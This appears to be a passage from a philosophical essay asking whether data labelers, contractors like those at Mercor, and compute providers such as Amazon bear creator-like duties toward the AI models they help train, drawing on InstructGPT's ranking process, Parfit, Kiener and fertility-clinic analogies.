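*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued the text a user typed, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data firm. The contractors first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts (users' questions and requests). Then, for each of 33,207 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from best to worst.

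People can't rank answers fast enough to guide a whole training run, so OpenAI fitted a second program, called a reward model, to predict their rankings by giving each answer a score. A labeler who ranks six answers has in effect compared 15 pairs, and for each pair the fitting process raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a labeler would prefer the first answer. With no gap, the probability is 50 percent, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88 percent. If a labeler prefers the answer that was 2 points behind, her choice affects the scores about seven times as strongly as the expected choice would have.

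In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers instead of people. The training program then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version trained on the sample answers, because it might otherwise have learned strange answers that the reward model overrated.

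### Experts, checklists and automatic graders

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026) reports that chatbots trained on simple ratings became good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Code was an exception, because a program can check whether it runs. Nobody has a test like that for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes one good.

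The article follows Katya, a former journalist who lost her marketing work to AI and then took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data. She joined several hundred people writing questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. On her next project, she rated a chatbot's conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

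Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that they include doctors and lawyers. OpenAI was reportedly also working with former investment bankers and music students at Juilliard.

Once people have written the rules, another model can apply them. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early example, in which OpenAI used classifiers based on GPT-4 to check whether GPT-4's answers broke human-written rules. With automatic grading, people have to give fewer ratings, but whoever writes the rules can have more influence. A labeler who ranks six answers affects the judgment of only those six, while a grading program can apply a checklist she writes to every attempt the model makes at the question.

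### One labeler out of forty

Suppose Leila was one of the 40 people who worked on InstructGPT, they shared the ranking equally, and every prompt came with six answers. She would have ranked the answers to about 830 prompts. That amounts to 12,450 of the roughly 498,000 pairs compared, or 2.5 percent. Each of her rankings would be about 0.003 percent of the total. On a current project with 3,000 workers, her whole share would be about 0.03 percent.

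OpenAI would still have made InstructGPT without Leila's rankings, because GPT-3 already existed and the other 39 labelers had supplied plenty of data. So Leila isn't a but-for cause of the model's existence, though the 40 labelers together may be. She doesn't seem to be an INUS condition either, because a minimal set of conditions sufficient for the model wouldn't include both her rankings and everyone else's. The reply that she didn't cause the model to exist therefore works for Leila, although the equivalent reply about the child failed for the embryologist.

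Whether Leila affects which model exists depends, as it did for Ines, on whether the model is the file or the character that users recognize. If it is the file, she does affect it, because leaving out one ranking would slightly change the final numbers. But a different random seed would change them too, so Leila here is like the caller who delays a couple by five minutes and so changes which child they conceive. If the model is the character, it would almost certainly have been the same one without her.

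The best evidence on how much the chatbot's behavior would have changed without Leila comes from an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues. They divided their labelers into five groups, fitted reward models to the rankings of four groups, and tested how well these predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers whose rankings had been used to fit the models. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, so there was little room for improvement. If leaving out a group of eight people makes so little difference, leaving out Leila should usually make less. But the experiment measured the reward model's average accuracy rather than the chatbot's behavior, and the average could stay nearly the same even if the results on an unusual subject changed a lot.

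The embryologist's influence is different because she chooses one sperm, and that choice alone determines which child the egg will become. Forty embryologists can't blend their choices into one child, so none of them could shift the result by a fortieth.

### Whether a small share excuses

Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024, now critiques AI-generated news articles for Mercor. Futurism quotes him as telling the Wall Street Journal, "If I were to stop doing this, would that stop it?" He thinks it wouldn't. He was talking about his profession, but a labeler could say the same about duties to a model. His argument differs from the embryologist's excuse that a colleague would have replaced her, because the result would be much the same even if nobody replaced him.

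Derek Parfit attacked this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can notice the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

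Suppose a company wants a chatbot that begs convincingly for mercy, and asks 3,000 labelers to rank its pleas by how desperate they sound. If the model can suffer, and training it to beg makes it suffer, Leila can't defend her rankings by pointing out that they made up only 0.03 percent of the data, because the torturers could say something similar. If she has reason to think the model might suffer, she should refuse to do the ranking.

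Parfit's argument establishes only what a labeler shouldn't do. A torturer who stops pressing the button may owe his victims an apology and a contribution to their medical bills, but he doesn't have to care for all thousand of them for life. Ordinary labeling may also involve no wrong to share, since rating whether a chatbot has explained a tax form clearly is presumably harmless, however many people do it.

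Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, the difficulty is that too many people are responsible, not that nobody is. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still can't act as if the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against.

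Kiener then considers harm with several causes. Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tires that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks that Carol and Dan must each answer for all of it, just as two assassins whose bullets kill only in combination are each responsible for a death, not for half of one. Adding more contributors doesn't excuse any of them. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer, and it may be fair to ask others first, but she still has to answer.

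This argument concerns harm that AI does to people, not duties that people have to AI. To apply it to Leila's effect on the model, we would have to show that labelers must guard against harming the model, and people disagree about whether they must. Even then, she would owe only an explanation of what she did and why, and Kiener says that a blameless person's explanation can be short.

Many people can each owe an explanation for the same thing, because one person's account doesn't make another's redundant. It is harder for many people to each have a parent's duty. If all 40 labelers had to bring up the model, each would need some say in its training and use, and they would get in each other's way, as 40 parents would if each could choose a child's school. So even if all 40 were responsible for how the model turned out, they wouldn't necessarily each have a parent's duty to it.

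Kiener worries that nobody could hold so many people responsible in practice, and that it would be arbitrary to pick out a few. The second worry is less serious for duties to a model. We have good reason to look to the AI company first, because it decided to make the model and everyone else was carrying out its plan.

### Working for an unnamed client

Leila can therefore say she was acting for the company, but she may not know which company. Katya's managers called it only "the client," and nobody told her what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was canceled. On a project for a leading AI lab described in bianet's *Humans in the machine*, the team leaders seemed not to know from one day to the next whether the work would continue. In other cases the client is known. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta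 and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor told thousands of contractors in 2025 that they would no longer work on a large project for Meta.

Katya meets Hanna's first condition, since she works for Mercor and Mercor works for the client. But she doesn't meet the assurance condition, because she can't look up what a company has promised its models if she doesn't know its name. An embryologist who never meets her patients can at least rely on the clinic's duty to consider the child's welfare, but a data broker has no similar duty to find out how its clients treat their models.

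Taken literally, then, the exception doesn't cover Katya. But she would need it only if she otherwise had a creator's duties, and she doesn't, because one labeler among hundreds doesn't cause the model to exist. She can still be responsible for what she helps do to the model, though she might plead ignorance.

Ignorance usually excuses people who had no reason to suspect anything and no easy way to find out. If a courier delivers a sealed box for an unnamed customer, we don't blame him when it turns out to contain stolen medicine. But if the box is open and he can see what is in it, not knowing the customer's name doesn't excuse him. A labeler is more like the courier with the open box, because she can read the instructions and the answers she has to rank, although she doesn't know who the client is. If those answers include pleas for mercy, she knows the most important fact about her work.

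A rater who doesn't know the client has a better excuse for what she fails to do afterwards. Suppose Katya reads two years later that some chatbots show signs of distress when users criticize them, and she remembers rewarding apologetic answers. She can't warn the company, because she doesn't know whether it used her ratings, or in which model. On Kiener's view, she could still have to answer for her part, even without fault or foresight. But she could truthfully say only that she followed the instructions and nobody told her what they were for.

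The company is responsible for that ignorance. It may have good commercial reasons for hiding its name, but it can't then blame labelers for not checking what would happen to the model. The doctors who unknowingly transferred He Jiankui's edited embryos were in a similar position to the labelers. If a company hides information its workers would need to judge a project, it has to judge the project more carefully itself.

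The professional role reply doesn't help labelers much. The clinician's role excuses her partly because clinics nearly always make children for people who will raise them, and nobody can say the same of models. Many labelers also don't keep a role for long. According to Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. She could hardly have monitored seven models, even if she had known which ones they were. Millum's theory does excuse labelers, as it excuses clinicians, because no community understands rating a chatbot's answers as a way of taking responsibility for it.

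A labeler also has more to lose by refusing work than Ines, who can negotiate a contract. Katya was saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment when her first project ended. She accepted the second at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction call. Workers on the project bianet described worried that they could lose their jobs over one badly rated task. Under such pressure, it is unreasonable to expect a labeler to give up her income because a model might conceivably mind being asked about tax forms, though the pressure doesn't make it acceptable to help with something plainly cruel.

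### A small share of the model but a large share of a trait

The people who ranked answers for InstructGPT did little of the work of building it, but as a group they had a large effect on how it behaved. Training it took less than 2 percent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3, yet labelers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. If a maker's duties depend on shaping what a being is like, as He Jiankui's duties to the girls whose embryos he edited seem to, then labelers as a group have a stronger connection to the model than their share of the work suggests.

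Labelers shared the decision about what to reward with the researchers who instructed them. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed possible outcomes from cracking the pumpkin to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. If they are right, the people who wrote that instruction contributed more to this habit than any labeler who followed it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that they trained the model toward their own preferences as well as the labelers', because they wrote the guidelines and answered questions about difficult cases.

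An individual labeler can still have a large effect on a particular trait. Suppose that only 12 of the 33,207 prompts ask the model how it would feel about being switched off, and that all 12 go to Leila. Those prompts are less than 0.04 percent of the total, but her rankings would be the only direct evidence of how people want the model to answer that question. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, each comparison usually came from only one labeler, so nobody else may have checked hers. If she always ranks cheerful answers first, she may influence what the model says about being switched off more than the other 39 labelers combined.

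Her responsibility for this trait depends on who chose it. If the company told her in its guidelines to prefer cheerful answers, she can say that the company chose the trait. If the company left the decision to her, she chose the trait, though the company chose to let her decide. If the company told her to rank honest uncertainty first and she secretly rewarded cheerfulness because she liked it better, she is in Cline's position on a very small scale. She can't say that she acted on the company's behalf, because it didn't ask for what she did.

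None of this would require her to look after the model. But like Ines, she knows something the company may not. One person supplied all the rankings on a subject that could matter if models have interests. She should say so while she still has access to the project, and a sentence in the comments box would be enough. Someone at the company then has to read it. On the project bianet described, team leaders rarely answered questions, and some had written "No DMs!" on their profiles. If nobody reads Leila's note for that reason, the company can't fairly blame her for not doing more.

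## Companies that rent out the computers for training

Leila's rankings have no effect until a program uses them to adjust the model, and many AI companies rent the computers for this from a compute provider. Leila slightly affects what the model is like, though the company would have made it without her. The provider, by contrast, supplies computing power, which every training run needs, but it may never see a prompt, a ranking or an answer.

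### What Amazon supplies to Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced on April 20 that Amazon would supply up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity for training and running Claude, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Anthropic was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and expected nearly one gigawatt of capacity by the end of the year. According to DataCenterNews, the deal covers three generations of Trainium chips, with an option to buy later ones.

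Typically, the provider houses, powers, cools and connects the chips, and replaces the ones that fail. The customer's engineers log in remotely and load the data, the objective and the training program. Ines could run her stage of training from another country without speaking to the technicians who maintain the machines.

The provider can see how many chips a customer is using, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. If thousands of chips run at full capacity for weeks, the customer is probably training a large model. But these measurements don't show what the model is being trained to do, such as explain tax forms or beg for mercy. To find out, the provider would have to look through the customer's files, but its contract may forbid this and encryption may make the files unreadable.

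A computing provider can stop a training run by cutting off the power or closing the customer's account, but it can't make the training gentler, because the customer controls the data and the objective. Stopping the run may only delay it, since a customer with a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere can continue on another provider's machines. Switching providers is easier for a small company than for Anthropic, because no provider has a million chips sitting unused.

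### Landlords, investors and companies with their own machines

Suppose Omar owns a data center and rents 10,000 chips for six weeks to the company that hired Ines. He has no other role in making the model and no rights in it, and his rent is the same whether or not anyone ever uses it.

Amazon has more at stake in Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Amazon links tighten* reports that Amazon is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $20 billion more. But paying for something doesn't by itself make a person its maker. If Nadia's aunt pays for the IVF treatment because she wants a great-nephew, she doesn't become his parent. It would be different if she had paid on condition that she could choose the embryo or decide whether the treatment went ahead. Likewise, an investor that could order a particular model, or veto one, would be a commissioning party alongside the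 AI company. An investor that only hopes for a profit is more like the shareholders who may not know that a model exists.

More than 100,000 customers also run Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. If running a model can harm it, a company that sells the use of the model has some responsibility for what customers do to it, even if the company owns no shares in the developer and had no part in the training. The company could ban pointless cruelty to the model, as Anthropic did for its own users.

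Other companies train models on their own computers. Google does this with Gemini, and Amazon has its own models, called Nova. Amazon can therefore rent computers to a small start-up, invest in Anthropic and be the commissioning party for Nova, so we can't work out what it owes a model just from the fact that it owns the computers.

Owning the computers adds little to the duties of a company that has already decided to make a model. A couple with an incubator at home would owe their child no more than a couple who used the clinic's. But a company that owns its computers has no outside supplier that might refuse the work, and if it goes bankrupt, its creditors get both the model and the machines that hold it.

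### The embryologist or the maker of the incubator

If Omar had turned Ines's client away, the client could have rented computers from a competitor and used the same data, objective and seed. The model would have been almost the same, apart from small rounding differences between machines. So although no model would exist without computers, Omar has only a weak claim to be a but-for cause of this one. Replacing the embryologist would probably have meant a different child. Amazon has a stronger claim than Omar, because without its chips Anthropic might have had to wait or train a smaller model.

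The provider may also pass Mackie's INUS test, since any set of conditions that produces a model in this way must include enough computing. But the computers don't have to be Omar's.

Omar's machines carry out every adjustment to the model, including the last. But Omar himself agreed to rent them out and then provided them as agreed. After he signs, Ines makes the free and informed choices that determine what the model is like. So Omar, unlike the embryologist, can fairly say that he isn't a proximate cause.

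This makes Omar more like the maker of the clinic's incubator than like the embryologist. An embryo would die without the incubator, but its maker didn't choose the egg, the sperm or the embryo, and people don't consider him a parent. Unlike the maker, whose work is usually finished by the time the clinic uses the incubator, Omar keeps the machines running and could switch them off, so he can still act if he learns something disturbing during the run.

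### Knowledge, control and a shared purpose

Suppose one of the client's engineers tells Omar halfway through the run that it is training a chatbot to beg convincingly for mercy. Knowing this doesn't make Omar one of the model's makers, just as a landlord who discovers that his tenant is holding dogfights doesn't become the dogs' owner. But the landlord shouldn't simply keep collecting the rent, and Omar should stop the run if there is a real chance that the model can suffer. He has a stronger reason to refuse than Leila does, because she can withhold only her own rankings, while he can at least interrupt the whole run. Without such a warning, he doesn't have to read his customers' files, any more than a landlord has to search his tenants' homes.

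Suppose Omar's engineers start helping the client. They rewrite some of its software to run faster on his chips, which may take months but hardly changes what the model will be like. Then the client asks them to choose the training data and decide which answers to reward. They are now doing Ines's job, so Omar's firm has the same duties as she does, including the duty to pass on what it knows about the training. These duties depend on which decisions the engineers make, not how long they spend on the work.

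A provider can also want the training to happen for reasons beyond the rent. Constellation Research describes Anthropic as a key customer for AWS because Anthropic shows that Amazon's chips can train models. But Anthropic had its own reasons for wanting to make Claude, and Amazon's interest in advertising its chips doesn't make Claude Amazon's project.

But a chip company that trained a model only to show what its chips could do, and had no further use for it, couldn't say that it had only supplied the equipment. It would be in the same position as Victor's employer, which had babies made to test its incubators.

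### Keeping weights and keeping embryos

When a training run ends, the finished model may stay on the provider's disks. The provider then holds it for the AI company, much as a clinic holds frozen embryos for its patients. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

On March 4, 2018, a storage tank failed at the Pacific Fertility Center in San Francisco, and about 3,500 frozen eggs and embryos thawed, according to Courthouse News. BioNews' *15 million awarded for eggs and embryos lost in tank failure* reports that the clinic blamed a defect in the tank, while the manufacturer, Chart, accused the clinic of misusing it and failing to respond to alarms. In 2021 a federal jury found Chart 90 percent responsible and the clinic 10 percent. It awarded nearly $15 million to three women who had lost eggs and a couple who had lost embryos.

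Gibbs Law Group's *Pacific Fertility Center Litigation* gives the findings against Chart in more detail. The tank was defective in both design and manufacture. Chart had also known for years that its controller, which monitored the liquid nitrogen, tended to malfunction and give constant false alarms, but had negligently failed to recall or refit it.

A company that only makes fertility equipment can have serious duties, even though it never handles an egg or meets a patient. A compute provider has similar duties. Some faulty chips produce wrong results without reporting an error, and a provider that knows its chips do this has to warn its customers, even if the model could not be harmed.

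Chart and the clinic were accountable to the patients. Insurance Journal reports that more than $14 million of the award was for the patients' pain, suffering and emotional distress, and Law & Crime reports that the jury also compensated them for the value of what they had lost. None of this required deciding whether an embryo has interests of its own. Similarly, a provider can owe its customer great care with a model's weights even if nobody can owe the model anything.

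A keeper's duties also differ from a parent's. A clinic must keep an embryo as it is and hand it over when the patients ask for it, while parents have to help a child grow up. If the patients ask the clinic to discard the embryo, the clinic would normally wrong them by keeping it. A keeper can also pay to end a dispute, whereas John Buzzanca couldn't pay to end his duty to Jaycee. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients settle with maker of freezer tank that failed* reports that patients later settled with Chart for an undisclosed sum, and Law & Crime notes that some of the lawsuits over a similar failure in Cleveland also ended in settlements.

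Weights are easier to protect from accidents than eggs or embryos because they can be copied. One of the San Francisco patients, Chloe Poynton, lost nine eggs, and no clinic could have kept duplicates of them. A company can keep copies of a model in three cities, so a fire in one destroys nothing it can't replace. But somebody can also steal a copy, leaving the original untouched, and run it in ways the company would never allow, so whoever stores the weights has to guard against theft as well as fire.

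Suppose the AI company collapses and stops paying, and Omar, not Ines, has the only copy of the model. His contract lets him wipe the disks after 30 days. He may not know which file is the model, and if the files are encrypted he can't open them. Even so, like Ines, he should keep the files until he has asked whoever is winding up the company. His duty comes from having the file. A storage firm that took no part in the training would have the same duty, and if Omar's machines had trained the model but somebody else had the only copy, it wouldn't be up to him whether to wipe it.

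### How 272 experts rated responsibility

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on who is responsible for addressing 24 risks from AI, including "AI welfare and rights." Between September and November 2025, they ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and may then change their answers.

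The experts scored seven types of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, divides responsibility into three parts:

- Obligation is how far an actor should "proactively lead or initiate efforts" to address the risk.
- Capability is how far it has the specialized skills and resources to do so.
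- Causal influence is how far it "causes or contributes to the harms."

For most risks, the experts gave the highest scores to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave infrastructure providers comparatively low scores overall, but moderate to high scores for many individual risks. This category covers companies that supply computing, data or both, so it groups Omar with firms like Mercor that sell training data. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these two kinds of supplier carry different responsibility.

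The experts' comments about providers fit the distinction between renting out machines and making choices. Writing about discrimination by AI, one expert couldn't see how to hold infrastructure providers responsible for anything without giving up privacy. Another thought them highly responsible, because many developers switch on the provider's own tool for detecting bias and trust it to work. Saeri and colleagues regard such disagreements as largely normative. They depend on how much weight to give to near and distant causes, and more data won't settle that.

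The experts also rated how responsible each type of actor is for AI welfare, but Saeri and colleagues reported those ratings only in a supplement. The comments showed that some experts had been thinking about harm to AI systems and others about harm to people. One called developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible because they design and train the models. Another was almost certain there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, we might cause far more suffering than factory farming ever has.

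The severity scale also caused trouble. It covered ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but none in which an AI system was the victim. The instructions were to "use the Human/Civil Rights column and adjust for AI systems where appropriate," and experts commented that they found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues warn that the low ratings for AI welfare don't mean the experts considered it unimportant.

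Even clear ratings would not tell us who has anything like a parental duty to a model. The study was about who should deal with a type of risk, whereas a parent owes care to a particular child. It also combined each actor's obligation, capability and causal influence into a single score. Suppose we used the same method to rate responsibility for addressing child neglect in Gaston's city. The social services department would rightly score very high, because it has trained staff, money and a legal mandate. Gaston might score rather low, because he has no training and little money. Those scores would be useful for setting the city's budget, but Loretta could still ask Gaston for support.
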